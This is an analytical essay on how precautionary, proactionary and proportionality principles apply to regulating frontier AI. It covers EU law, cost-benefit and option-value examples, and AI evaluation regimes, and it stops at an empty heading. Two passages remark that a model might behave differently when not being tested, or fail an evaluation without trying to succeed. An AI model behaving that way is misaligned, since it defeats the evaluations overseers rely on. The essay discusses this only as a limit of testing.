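# Proportionate and Adaptive Precaution for Frontier AI

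## The precautionary principle, the proactionary principle and the rules between them

The precautionary principle is a family of rules under which serious possible harm justifies protective action before the harm is proven. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Cass Sunstein (2003) traced it to German environmental policy of the mid-1970s and noted that variations of it had since appeared in at least fourteen international documents. Under the opposing proactionary principle, people may innovate by default, and anyone who wants to restrict an innovation must justify the restriction with evidence of harm. Middle rules, which lie between the two, let development go ahead under conditions.

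The dispute between the two principles is older than modern AI, but it is now part of the debate on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Charlie Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, argues for a course between relying on industry self-regulation and voluntary standards and restricting frontier models until developers can adequately prove them safe. What each principle requires helps explain why so many people look for such a course.

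### Two forms of precaution

The usual motive for precaution is that regulators have ignored warnings in the past. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the example of asbestos, whose danger regulators disregarded because nobody had proven that it caused lung disease. In such cases, the proof often came too late to prevent severe damage.

Governments responded to that pattern in 1992 with Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*. It bars them from using scientific uncertainty to justify postponing "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation when there is a threat of "serious or irreversible damage". This is the standard example of the weak form of the precautionary principle. It applies only to grave harms and to measures worth their cost, and it rules out one excuse for inaction without requiring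 any particular action. A government can still comply while leaving a suspect chemical on the market if it has a reason other than scientific uncertainty.

The strong form dates from January 1998, when the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN) convened 32 treaty negotiators, activists, scholars and scientists for three days at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. SEHN published their statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement drops both of Rio's limits, as any threat of harm to health or the environment is enough to justify precaution and the text contains no test of cost. Precautionary measures "should be taken" even if science has not fully established some of the causal links, and the burden of proof moves from the public to whoever proposes the activity.

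The burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive. Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, gives the example of a company that wants to build a plant near an environmentally fragile area. Traditionally, the company could build unless the regulator showed that the plant posed a meaningful danger. Under the Wingspread rule, the company can build only if it shows that the plant is safe. With the same inconclusive studies, the company could therefore build under the traditional rule but not under the Wingspread rule.

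The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a reversed burden of proof requires the proponent to prove safety up to some threshold, just as an opponent would otherwise have to prove harm up to one. Critics often take it to require proof of absolute safety, which nobody could supply, but the encyclopedia treats this as a misconception. Almost everything then depends on how high the threshold is, and the Wingspread statement does not set one.

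The case for reversing the burden of proof rests largely on who has, or could obtain, information about the risk. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), which applies international law to AI, takes the argument from Judge Weeramantry's dissent in the *Nuclear Tests* proceedings. A party that threatens irreversible damage may hold most of the information about the threat, so it makes sense to ask that party to prove safety, and to ask the same of AI developers before they put a product on the market. Noah Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, adds that the rule gives firms a reason to research the risks they create. A firm may prefer not to investigate if its product counts as safe until someone proves otherwise. This argument assumes that the firm could determine whether its product is safe by investigating.

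Many formulations fall between Rio and Wingspread. Sunstein reproduces a scale by the legal scholar Richard Stewart. In the weakest version, uncertainty does not stop regulators from acting. A stricter version requires them to keep an activity some margin below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm. The next requires the best available technology unless the activity's supporters can show that the activity poses no appreciable risk, and the strictest prohibits the activity unless they can show this. Precaution therefore does not always require prohibition, since an activity can proceed under a safety margin or a technology requirement.

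### Innovation as the default

The philosopher Max More set out the opposing view in *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), which grew out of a 2004 summit of the Extropy Institute, a transhumanist organisation. More argues that freedom to innovate is valuable to humanity, so the burden of proof "belongs to those who propose restrictive measures". He accuses advocates of precaution of imagining each new technology at its worst while assuming that restraint does no harm. He argues that if earlier generations had applied the precautionary principle widely, they would have gone without chlorinated water, electricity and X-rays.

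More would still consider restricting an activity if its potential impact were both significantly probable and significantly severe. He wants restrictions to be proportionate to the probable effects, and he asks decision makers to set a trigger for revisiting their decisions. But he also ranks known and proven threats above hypothetical ones. Because the worst possible harms of frontier AI have not happened yet, that ranking almost settles the question against restrictions aimed at preventing them.

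Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, turned the same idea into a programme for legislators called "permissionless innovation". The Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation* defines it as the view that experimentation with new technologies "should generally be permitted by default" unless someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. Thierer applied this to AI in *The Proper Governance Default for AI* (2022), an essay on the Technology Liberation Front blog. He grants that many hybrids are possible but argues that the law still has to start closer to either a red light or a green one.

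Thierer argues for green because engineers improve technologies by trial and error. A rule that requires permission before the trial prevents the errors, but also prevents people from learning from them. This loss is hard to see because it consists of things nobody built. Advance review also misses some harms that come to light only in use. Thierer therefore prefers remedies that follow the harm, such as lawsuits, product recalls and consumer protection law. He also doubts that regulators keep up, and cites a 2017 survey by the consultancy Deloitte which found that 68 percent of US federal regulations had never been updated.

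Thierer makes one large exception, accepting precaution as the right default where the potential harms are highly probable, immediate, irreversible, catastrophic or directly threatening to life. He puts autonomous weapons in this group but leaves out the vast majority of AI. The exception follows from his argument, because trial and error works only when people can survive the errors and correct them. Part of the dispute over frontier AI is therefore about whether the most capable models belong in this group. Thierer was writing in May 2022 about AI in general, most of which is mundane.

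When the evidence is inconclusive, a regulator who follows Wingspread stops the activity, one who follows More lets it proceed, and one who follows Rio may do either.

### The dilemma

That last result is half of a well-known objection, which the philosopher Daniel Steel, a defender of the principle, calls the dilemma objection in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*. According to this objection, the principle forbids too much if read strongly, because precautions carry risks of their own and so are prohibited too, and almost nothing if read weakly, because no reasonable person insists on complete certainty before taking precautions.

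Sunstein argues that the strong precautionary principle gives no direction at all, which he regards as a deeper fault than giving bad direction. In his examples, precaution against one harm can cause another. Slow approval of medicines protects patients from badly tested drugs but deprives them of good ones. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Some substitutes for asbestos are themselves carcinogenic. His fullest example is arsenic in American drinking water. The Clinton administration wanted to cut the legal limit from 50 parts per billion to 10. The change would have cost over $200 million a year, and estimates of the lives it would save ranged from about five a year to over a hundred. The head of the Environmental Protection Agency also worried that the expense would close some local water systems and drive people to private wells with worse contamination. A regulator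 who must avoid every possible harm to health could therefore neither tighten the limit nor leave it alone.

Ethics Unwrapped compares the benefits that tight controls on AI might forgo, such as faster vaccine development, with the catastrophic outcomes that many experts fear but cannot quantify. It concludes that the precautionary principle probably offers little help in weighing one against the other.

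Some defenders of the strong form add a minimum standard of evidence, so that speculation alone does not trigger the rule. Steel explains that this fails because harms caused by the precaution can meet the same standard. If regulators require some laboratory evidence of harm, and have it for both the harm they want to prevent and a harm the precaution would cause, the rule still recommends both taking the precaution and not taking it.

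Another reply is that Sunstein attacks a straw man. Most formulations of the principle cover only severe dangers, and the harms of regulating and of not regulating are seldom equal, an argument the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws from the economist Alan Randall. This reply is persuasive for asbestos but helps less with frontier AI, where the dispute over restriction is about whether regulating or not regulating would do more harm.

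Sunstein calls the weak form a truism but thinks it is useful against people who demand certainty. He cites a 1998 survey in which nearly a fifth of Americans opposed any costly step on global warming until "we are sure" that it is a problem. Steel goes further and reads the weak form as a restriction on how governments decide: they should avoid any decision procedure that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. Cost-benefit analysis can be paralysed in this way when nobody can supply the probabilities it needs. Steel's reading does constrain regulators, though it does not tell them which precaution to choose.

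### Conditions instead of a yes or a no

Steel's solution to the dilemma is proportionality, the requirement that the cost and severity of a precaution match the risk it addresses. Because even a mild precaution can do harm, having options short of a ban is not enough to resolve the dilemma, and Steel adds formal tests to deal with this. Under proportionality, the regulator asks how much evidence there is, how serious the threat is and how strong a remedy the two together justify, rather than whether the threat is bad enough to forbid the activity. Randall's version of the principle takes this form, and all three quantities can be adjusted. Sunstein, though hostile to the strong form of the principle, sketches a similar approach for the weak form, in which weak evidence of harm might justify only further research, better evidence a duty to tell the public about the risk, and still better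 evidence regulation of the activity itself.

Middle rules leave room for such adjustment, unlike a flat prohibition or permission by default. They also allow for changing evidence, since a precaution that suits this year's evidence may not suit next year's. Adaptive precaution is designed in advance to tighten or loosen as evidence arrives. People on both sides of the older dispute want something like it. More includes a trigger for revisiting decisions, and Thierer complains about regulations that nobody updates. LawAI's *Radical Optionality* (2026) announces an essay by the institute's Christoph Winter and Bullock on "radical optionality", a current proposal for AI. Under this proposal, governments should avoid over-regulating now while they build the capacity to regulate far more advanced systems if and when those arrive.

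Medicines are a familiar example of permission under conditions. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, describes how this works in the United States. A company must test a new drug extensively in the laboratory and on supervised human subjects before the Food and Drug Administration allows it on the market. The company bears the burden of showing that the drug meets acceptable safety standards. Monitoring continues after approval because no one can anticipate every effect in advance. AEI doubts that this model transfers to large language models and would rather regulate specific applications than AI as a whole. Under that approach, regulators would still have to write conditions, but for uses instead of models.

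### What the rules ask of an AI developer

An AI system is aligned if it reliably pursues what its developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. Alignment differs from capability, which is what the system can do. Assurance is justified confidence, to a stated standard, that a system has a property such as alignment. Drug trials, for example, provide assurance that a drug is acceptably safe at a given dose for a given illness. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. It is roughly equivalent to the file a drug company submits for approval.

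Proposals for AI differ on when a developer should have to produce a safety case. *Evaluation Framework for AI Systems in "the Wild"* (2025) calls for one at the design stage, before development begins, together with a licensing system. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) focuses on the division of labour, in which governments decide how severe an impact they will accept and developers have to demonstrate that their models are safe. The burden of proof falls on the developer, as the Wingspread participants' principle would have it, but the developer has to argue only that the model meets a stated level of risk or confidence, not prove that it is harmless.

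Four rules between the two principles are the classic ones for frontier AI. A reversibility requirement either forbids steps that people cannot undo or allows them only with a much stronger justification. Staged deployment widens access to a model in steps, with a review between steps and the option to go back. An if-then commitment is a promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model has a certain capability, and to delay if they are not. Several AI companies have published such commitments. A measured threshold is a test result or estimated level of harm, fixed in advance, at which a developer must add safeguards or stop. Proposals in 2026 added pacing, which means deliberately delaying the date at which anyone develops AI of a given capability.

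Any of these rules can look strict on paper without changing what a developer does. A rule binds if, in realistic circumstances, it forbids something the developer would otherwise do, and the developer complies. The duty to run trials binds a drug company that would rather start selling immediately. A duty to withdraw a drug that kills everyone who takes it binds hardly any company, because companies would stop selling it anyway. A demanding rule also fails to bind if a company abandons it the first time it becomes expensive.

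The middle rules all allow a developer to proceed if some condition holds. This works for drug regulators because trials usually produce an answer, and a company without one stays off the market. For alignment, there may be no answer. Tests show how a model behaves while it is being tested, but alignment also includes how it behaves the rest of the time. If developers must show that a model is aligned and none of them can, following the rule amounts to a ban. If companies or regulators replace the condition with something they can measure, development continues without anyone having shown that the model is aligned. So for each middle rule, it matters a great deal what happens when the condition cannot be met.

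## How much precaution a risk justifies

A rule that allows development under certain conditions must specify how strict those conditions are. Proportionality is the usual guide. Lawyers, philosophers and economists have each turned it into a test, and the tests require different information. All of them are hard to apply when the possible loss is human extinction and experts disagree about its probability by orders of magnitude.

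### The legal test in the European Union

Proportionality is a binding principle of EU law. Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) set out its three parts in *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, a policy forum article in *Science*. A measure is suitable if it serves a legitimate aim and is at least minimally effective. It is necessary if no less restrictive measure would be equally effective. It is balanced if its burden does not clearly outweigh its benefit.

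Suppose a regulator wants to stop criminals from using a chatbot to write malware, and proposes to take the chatbot off the market. The measure is suitable, because it would work. It is unnecessary if the company could prevent the same misuse by checking who its users are. If no milder measure works as well, the regulator still has to consider whether the loss to everyone else clearly outweighs the benefit. The regulator has some leeway, both because the loss must clearly outweigh the benefit to rule out the measure and because courts allow discretion when an assessment is complex and a judge would be no better placed to make it.

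The European Commission applied proportionality to precaution in its *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000). It advised officials not to aim for zero risk, which rarely exists, and to consider less restrictive alternatives that give equivalent protection, such as tighter controls or provisional limits. A total ban is sometimes the only possible response, but it can also be disproportionate. Officials should also weigh the pros and cons of acting and of not acting, and not only in money, since EU case law gives public health more weight than economic considerations. They should include harms that would appear only after ten or twenty years, because people can reduce such risks only at the time of exposure.

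The European Commission measures proportionality against a "chosen level of protection" and treats the choice of that level as political. Two governments could therefore look at the same evidence, choose different levels and each adopt a proportionate measure. Governments can use this test to identify measures that go further than their chosen level requires, but not to decide what that level should be.

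The EU's AI Act scales its requirements to risk. It bans a few uses of AI, such as social scoring, and places extensive duties on high-risk uses, such as sifting job applications or running power grids. For some other uses it requires only disclosure, and it leaves most AI alone. Since August 2025, providers of the most advanced general-purpose models have also had to evaluate the systemic risks their models may pose. The Act does not specify how small a chance of catastrophe is acceptable.

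### Steel's two requirements

Steel answers the dilemma objection with formal tests of proportionality. He divides every application of the precautionary principle into a harm condition, a knowledge condition and a recommended precaution. Filling in all three gives one version of the principle, such as "If an activity might possibly cause irreversible harm, ban it." Another version requires some scientific evidence of irreversible harm and recommends a substitute for the activity where one is feasible.

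Proportionality limits which versions of the precautionary principle a regulator may use. Steel's consistency requirement is that the version used to justify a precaution must not also recommend against it. Efficiency requires the regulator to prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test. Uncertainty about which is less costly does not justify continual delay.

Suppose a version of the precautionary principle forbids anything that might lead to catastrophe. It cannot consistently justify a ban on frontier AI, because the ban might also lead to catastrophe, for example by depriving people of a vaccine that AI would have helped develop before a severe pandemic. A version with a stricter knowledge condition, such as evidence for a specific route to catastrophe, could justify the ban if such evidence exists for frontier AI but not for the ban.

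Steel's main example is climate change. He argues that unchecked warming could severely harm many millions of people, whereas estimates put the cost of an effective carbon tax at between 1 and 3.5 percent of gross world product by 2050. He counts the harm from warming as a catastrophe but not the cost of the tax, so a version of the precautionary principle that applies only to catastrophes recommends the tax and gives no reason against it.

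In a review of Steel's book, the philosopher Neil Manson objects that this relies on two easy cases. Steel does not define a catastrophe or explain how to compare a catastrophe for health with one for the economy. Manson also worries that Steel counts the same harm more than once. Steel would have scientists use precautionary standards of evidence, governments favour precautionary decision rules, and regulators then apply a version of those rules to the scientists' findings.

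Neither of Steel's requirements needs a numerical probability, which is an advantage when assessing a technology without a track record. But neither involves weighing a precaution's cost directly against its benefit, so a costly precaution passes if it is the least costly consistent one available.

### The cost formula

Economists do weigh the two directly. Suppose a precaution costs C and lowers the probability of a loss L from p to q. It is worth taking if

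(p − q)L > C.

The left side is the expected loss that the precaution prevents. Dividing both sides by L shows that the precaution must lower the probability by more than C/L to be justified.

Suppose a company fears that someone will steal customer data through a flaw in its AI system. The theft would cost $50 million, and a $2 million security audit would cut its probability from 6 percent to 1 percent. The audit would reduce the expected loss by 0.05 × $50 million, or $2.5 million, so it is worth buying. If the audit cut the probability only from 3 percent to 0.5 percent, it would reduce the expected loss by $1.25 million and would not be worth buying. The decision depends on the estimated probabilities, which the company can check against the records of similar companies.

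Now let L be the loss from human extinction. Valuing each of 8 billion lives at $10 million, a round number close to what US agencies use, makes L $80 quadrillion. A precaution that costs $1 trillion then passes if it lowers the probability of extinction by more than 1 in 80,000. One that costs $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, passes at 1 in 800. These figures ignore everyone not yet born. If counting future generations makes L a thousand times larger, the trillion-dollar precaution passes at 1 in 80 million, and with a large enough L, almost any C passes.

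The same arithmetic can also count against precaution. If a pause in AI development lowered the risk of extinction from AI by 1 in 10,000 but delayed a technology that would have lowered the risk from pandemics by 1 in 5,000, the pause would do more harm than good. When L is this large, C hardly matters, and the case for a precaution depends almost entirely on whether p − q is positive after counting all such side effects. Nobody can estimate probabilities that precisely for events that have never happened.

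*Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (Farber, 2022) gives runaway AI as an example of a catastrophe whose probability analysts often cannot quantify because it has no precedent. Farber warns that ignoring such outcomes could seriously skew the analysis. Leaving extinction out of the calculation has the same effect as setting its probability to zero, which is a very confident estimate.

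### Rules for the worst case

One way to stop tiny probabilities from dominating decisions is to exclude threats that are too far-fetched. The philosopher Jeroen Hopster notes that this minimum standard of plausibility has several names in the literature, including an "anti-paranoia requirement". It rules out invented catastrophes, but it is little help with frontier AI, because serious researchers disagree about whether the threat is plausible.

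Another approach, the maximin rule, does not use probabilities. It selects the option whose worst outcome is best. This is far too cautious for general use, as an example in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows. One option yields 7 or 6, depending on circumstances, and the other yields 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore restricts maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls:

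- Decision makers have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options they would reject could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes they consider are realistic.

Gardiner gives buying insurance as an everyday example. For frontier AI, the first and third conditions are plausible. People disagree about the second because many care a great deal about the medicines and wealth that AI might bring. The cautious option must also guarantee an acceptable minimum, and a pause by one company does not guarantee this if others continue.

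Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. If a precaution is sure to prevent a catastrophe with almost no downside, many other decision rules also recommend it, so the restricted rule gives little guidance for harder cases. *There is no core to precaution* argues against Gardiner that no single rule captures precaution, and that a handful of practices from navigation fit people's intuitions better than his rule does.

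People who agree to set probabilities aside can still disagree about which choice is cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson, in which a lake seems to be dying and adding iron acetate might save it. The lake's death is valued at −12, and the chemical's harm to animals that drink there at −5. Adding the chemical could lead to −17 if the lake dies anyway, while the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so maximin recommends doing nothing. The minimax regret rule instead minimises the largest shortfall from the best choice in hindsight. Doing nothing could turn out 7 worse than adding the chemical, while adding it could turn out at most 5 worse than doing nothing, so this rule recommends adding it. Applied to AI, minimax regret would give some weight to the benefits lost through a restriction, which maximin ignores unless they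 affect the worst case.

Sunstein, a well-known critic of the strong precautionary principle, accepts a version for catastrophes. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2006), he argues that it makes sense to take precautions against worst-case scenarios when catastrophic outcomes are possible, and he gives three reasons. People sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses. Politicians may delay without justification when the costs are immediate and the benefits come much later. And risk, where people can assign probabilities, differs from uncertainty, where they cannot. The first two are reasons to apply the cost formula properly, and only the third is a reason to go beyond it.

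In *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein calls the maximin rule "a terrible idea" for regulation in general because it is likely to reduce well-being, although he finds it attractive under certain conditions, such as when the worst cases are very bad and not improbable. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), he considers situations where nobody can assign probabilities, potentially including AI. He argues that eliminating the worst case causes serious problems in these situations if it imposes high risks and costs, gives up large benefits or "miracles", or creates uncertain risks of its own. A long halt to frontier AI could plausibly do all of these. That does not show that a halt would be wrong, but the size of the worst case cannot justify one by itself.

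*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for attending to the worst case. The first is that people cannot assign precise probabilities and should therefore decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The second is that worse outcomes deserve extra weight even when the probabilities are known. The difference matters for a rule that adapts to evidence, because someone who accepts only the first reason should relax their focus on the worst case as good estimates arrive, while someone who accepts the second might still want more precaution than the cost formula recommends.

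### False alarms and misses

In *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, the economist Kim Kaivanto (2025) distinguishes two mistakes a regulator can make, stopping a harmless innovation (a false alarm) and permitting a harmful one (a miss). Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, a statistical method for making decisions from noisy evidence, to find the threshold for intervention that minimizes the expected loss from both mistakes.

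The regulator first asks how many times likelier the evidence would be if the innovation were harmful than if it were harmless. Intervention is right when that number exceeds

(probability of harmless ÷ probability of harmful) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss),

where each cost is the extra cost compared with making the right decision.

Suppose an innovation has a 1 percent chance of being harmful, and failing to intervene against a harmful innovation is 1,000 times as bad as intervening against a harmless one. The formula gives a threshold of 99 × 1/1,000, or about 0.1. The regulator should therefore intervene unless the evidence favours harmlessness by more than ten to one.

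How often the evidence is that reassuring depends on how well the available tests separate harmful innovations from harmless ones. Kaivanto measures this with d′, the gap between the two groups' average test results in standard deviations. If test results in the example follow bell curves of equal width, a regulator whose tests have a d′ of 3 stops about 99 percent of harmful innovations and 23 percent of harmless ones. With a d′ of 1, it also stops 97 percent of the harmless ones. With a d′ of 0.2, it stops practically everything, because almost no result could be reassuring enough.

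Kaivanto compares the possible outcomes to traffic lights. If a miss has a far higher expected loss than a false alarm, the light is red and the regulator should intervene without waiting for better science. If a false alarm has the far higher expected loss, the light is green. In between, the light is amber, and the regulator should wait and monitor. The weak precautionary principle corresponds to the red light and the weak innovation principle to the green.

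The innovation principle comes from an industry group, the European Regulation and Innovation Forum, which has argued since 2013 that EU institutions should fully assess and address the effect of proposed rules on innovation. Kaivanto reads the weak form of this principle as a duty to count all the losses from false alarms. The weak precautionary principle of the Rio Declaration likewise fits a duty to count all the losses from misses. A regulator can do both in a single calculation, so the two principles are compatible. The same calculation includes harms caused by the precaution, which make a red light less likely.

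The strong forms are incompatible because each rules out trading off some value. Kaivanto cites a statement that a risky activity must stay prohibited until science shows that the damage "will not occur". On the other side, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, argues that speculative concerns should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI.

Both positions violate the continuity axiom of decision theory. According to this axiom, given a good, a middling and a terrible outcome, some chance of the terrible outcome is small enough to make a gamble between it and the good one exactly as attractive as having the middling one for certain. People accept such gambles when they drive to a restaurant. Someone who would accept no chance of the terrible outcome, however small, in effect treats it as infinitely bad. Treating misses as infinitely bad always produces a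 red light, and treating false alarms that way always produces a green one, so no evidence could make the two sides agree.

Extinction is hard to place under either the weak or the strong form of precaution. A person who treats extinction as enormously but finitely bad satisfies the axiom, yet given almost any realistic evidence will decide not to proceed. Unlike someone who follows the strong form, this person can still say what evidence would change the decision.

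Kaivanto acknowledges that the model has limits. The uses of general-purpose AI are open-ended, so nobody can list all the costs that the calculation needs, and interest groups will contest the figures. The amber zone also disappears when d′ falls to zero. Any imbalance in expected costs then determines the policy, and groups that see the costs differently will demand opposite policies. Kaivanto expects the same polarisation when the public stops trusting the science, even if the science is good.

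### How much testing a regulator may demand

Better tests raise d′ but cost money, so EU law requires demands for testing to be proportionate too. After workshops run by the Commission's AI Office, Mougan and colleagues worked out what the law's three-part proportionality test would mean for evaluations of AI models.

A suitable evaluation must be informative about the risk in question. It should reflect realistic conditions, detect meaningful changes in performance, bear on a specific route to harm and follow the standards of measurement science. A test that every new model passes, or that no model comes close to passing, does not detect such changes. An evaluation is necessary if no other is both at least as informative and less burdensome. The burden includes money, computing power, staff time and intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of a model. Balancing means judging whether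 the information justifies that burden, given the model's risk profile and the size of the company.

Mougan and colleagues illustrate this with the risk that an attacker uses a model to find and exploit unknown flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval is cheap, but it is artificial because it shows the model which sections of code contain the flaws. BountyBench is closer to the work of security experts and takes more effort to set up. CyberGym covers the most flaws and gives the strongest statistical evidence, apparently at the highest cost. Each can be necessary, because each is the cheapest of the three for some level of informativeness.

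They suggest that a regulator could start with the cheap test and require the others only if the results are inconclusive or point to higher risk. A model that clearly fails even when given the flawed code is unlikely to succeed in a real attack. To keep this approach precautionary, they put considerable weight on continuing to test until evaluators are adequately confident in their risk estimate.

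Giving models easy tests first, and harder ones only if they pass, is a sensible way to save effort on weaker models. It saves less on frontier models, which are the least likely to fail the easy tests. It also assumes that a model that fails was trying to succeed, so the result depends on the model's alignment as well as its capability. The approach is somewhat circular too, because the right amount of testing depends on a model's risk profile, which the tests are supposed to reveal. Mougan and colleagues propose starting from early indicators such as training data, development techniques and the number of potential users. They acknowledge that weighing the information from tests against their burden remains an open problem and ultimately requires a normative judgment.

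### When the probability is in dispute

The cost formula needs four inputs: the loss, the cost of the precaution, the probability of the loss without the precaution (p), and the probability with it (q). Public argument about AI tends to focus on p, but q matters just as much, because a precaution that leaves the probability unchanged has no benefit, however large the loss.

Suppose everyone agrees that a precaution would halve the risk of extinction and that extinction would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, but they disagree about how large the risk is now. The most the precaution could cost and still pass is then as follows.

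| Estimated probability of extinction | Highest cost that halving it justifies |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | $4 quadrillion |
| 1 in 1,000 | $40 trillion |
| 1 in 100,000 | $400 billion |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | $40 billion |

The range is too wide to settle how strict a rule should be. Under the formula, the top of the range would justify spending several times what the world produces in a decade, while the bottom would not justify a $50 billion precaution.

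When experts' estimates of a risk differ this widely, averaging them effectively lets the more pessimistic expert decide the result. If a regulator gives equal weight to 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000,000, the average is about 1 in 20, because the lower estimate contributes almost nothing. The European Commission's communication requires officials to take due account of minority scientific views if the scientists who hold them are credible, but it does not specify how much weight to give those views.

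Proportionality still gives some guidance to people who disagree about p. They can agree to adopt any precaution in this example that costs less than $40 billion, because it is proportionate on every estimate in the table. They can also agree to choose the cheaper of two equally effective precautions, as both the EU's necessity test and Steel's efficiency requirement call for.

For more expensive precautions, the formula can at least show what each side has to believe. A precaution that costs $1 trillion and halves the risk is worth taking if the probability of extinction is above 1 in 40,000. Its opponents therefore need to be confident that the probability is lower, that the precaution would not work, or that it would create comparable dangers. Its supporters need to explain why none of these is true.

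The remaining decision is partly about how much risk to accept, whether or not a government sets a numerical limit. Wide disagreement about the probability p is also a reason to prefer precautions that officials can later relax, since a measure that proves unnecessary is less of a burden if it can end early.

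## Reversibility and the value of waiting

Reversibility matters for risky activities as well as for precautions. Someone who takes an irreversible step gives up the chance to act on what they learn later. Economists have known how to value that chance since the 1970s. Their work provides the main argument for making AI developers keep their options open, but it also identifies cases where waiting gains nothing.

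### Option value

The classic example is a stretch of wilderness that a government could preserve or develop. A government that builds a dam there cannot get the wilderness back if it later discovers that people value it highly, but one that preserves the land can still build the dam if few people turn out to care.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, showed that because of this asymmetry, a planner who compares only the expected benefits of developing and preserving will develop too readily. The French economist Claude Henry showed the same thing that year. Even a planner who is indifferent to risk will make this mistake, because the comparison leaves out the value of deciding later with better information.

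Option value is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Economists often call Arrow and Fisher's version quasi-option value, to distinguish it from an older concept based on risk aversion. The OECD defines quasi-option value as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It arises only when there is uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. People can take a reversible step now and undo it if bad news arrives, and waiting without learning anything only delays the same decision.

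The theory of business investment contains a similar idea. A firm may do better to postpone building a factory, even one that would be profitable today, if it will soon know more about demand. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) relates this theory to the earlier work on wilderness.

### A worked example

A company is deciding whether to build and launch an AI system. With probability 0.1 the system is disastrous and causes a loss of 1,000. Otherwise it yields 150. Nobody can undo the disaster. Building now is worth

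0.9 × 150 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 35.

Never building is worth 0, so the system passes an ordinary cost-benefit test.

The company could also wait a year, which would reduce the benefit by 10, to 140. If it learns in that time whether the system is safe, it builds only if the system is safe, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 140 = 126. If it learns nothing, it builds anyway, and waiting is worth 0.9 × 140 − 0.1 × 1,000 = 26. Waiting is worth over three times as much as building now in the first case, but somewhat less than building now in the second.

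Most tests fall between these extremes. If a test catches a bad system with probability d and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth

126 − 100(1 − d) = 26 + 100d.

This exceeds 35 if d is above 0.09. Delay costs the company 9 on average, and each percentage point of detection is worth 1, so a test that catches only one bad system in ten is still just worth waiting for. If the test also rejects one safe system in five, the detection rate needed to justify waiting rises to more than 34 percent.

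These results depend on the disaster being irreversible. If the company could switch off a bad system after losing only 50, building now would be worth 0.9 × 150 − 0.1 × 50 = 130, which is more than it could gain by waiting for a perfect test.

If the disaster instead causes a loss of 2,000, building now is worth −65, which is worse than never building. Waiting is worth −74 + 200d if the company builds whenever the test raises no alarm. This is positive only if d exceeds 0.37, and that threshold rises with the size of the loss. With a weaker test, the company should not build even if the system passes.

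| Loss if the system is disastrous | Value of building now | Share of bad systems the test must catch for waiting to pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 35 | 9% |
| 2,000 | −65 | 37% |
| 10,000 | −865 | 87% |
| 100,000 | −9,865 | 99% |

Almost any information justifies a short delay when the stakes are moderate. When they are very high, waiting is better than abandoning the project only if the delay produces an excellent test, and the company never builds the system if no such test arrives.

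### When expected learning favours less caution

Arrow and Fisher assumed that information arrives with time, whether or not anyone develops the land. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, calls this "independent learning". The assumption suits a government waiting for ecologists to finish a survey, but it suits AI less well because some facts about advanced systems may emerge only when researchers can study them. A company that stops building might wait for years and learn little. If a small, reversible step would produce the information, option value is a reason to take that step rather than wait.

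Even when information arrives by itself, expecting it can make people less cautious now. The economist Larry Epstein showed in 1980 that the prospect of better information can shift an early decision toward more or less caution, depending on how the early choice affects later payoffs. Whether to build the dam is an all-or-nothing decision, but many precautions are a matter of degree, and later knowledge can substitute for them.

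The AI company in the example could buy a containment system that costs 20 and halves the loss from a disaster. If the company expects to learn nothing before launch, its expected loss is 100, so containment saves 50 and is worth buying. If it expects to have a test that catches 90 percent of bad systems, its expected loss is only 10, so containment saves 5 and is not worth buying. The company rationally takes less precaution now because it expects to learn more before launch. But skipping containment is a serious mistake if the test turns out to be worse than the company expected.

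*Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) studies a more general case, in which people consume something that may cause damage later, such as fossil fuel, while scientists gradually discover how severe the damage is. Consuming less now leaves future decision makers more room to respond if the news is bad. But they will also be better informed, which makes their position less risky and gives people today less reason to hold back on their behalf. In the model, scientific progress leads to earlier prevention only if people's prudence is more than twice their aversion to risk. Prudence here means, roughly, how much more people save when the future becomes more uncertain.

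Gollier and Treich (2003), in *Decision-Making under Scientific Uncertainty*, looked for the conditions under which standard economic theory justifies the precautionary principle. In a chapter on option value and precaution, they accept that irreversibility favours flexibility, but conclude that opposing effects weaken the economic basis for the general advice to keep more options open when uncertainty is greater.

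The opposing effects are weakest when the early decision is nearly all-or-nothing and no later action could repair the damage. Some AI decisions fit that description much better than others.

### Which AI decisions people can undo

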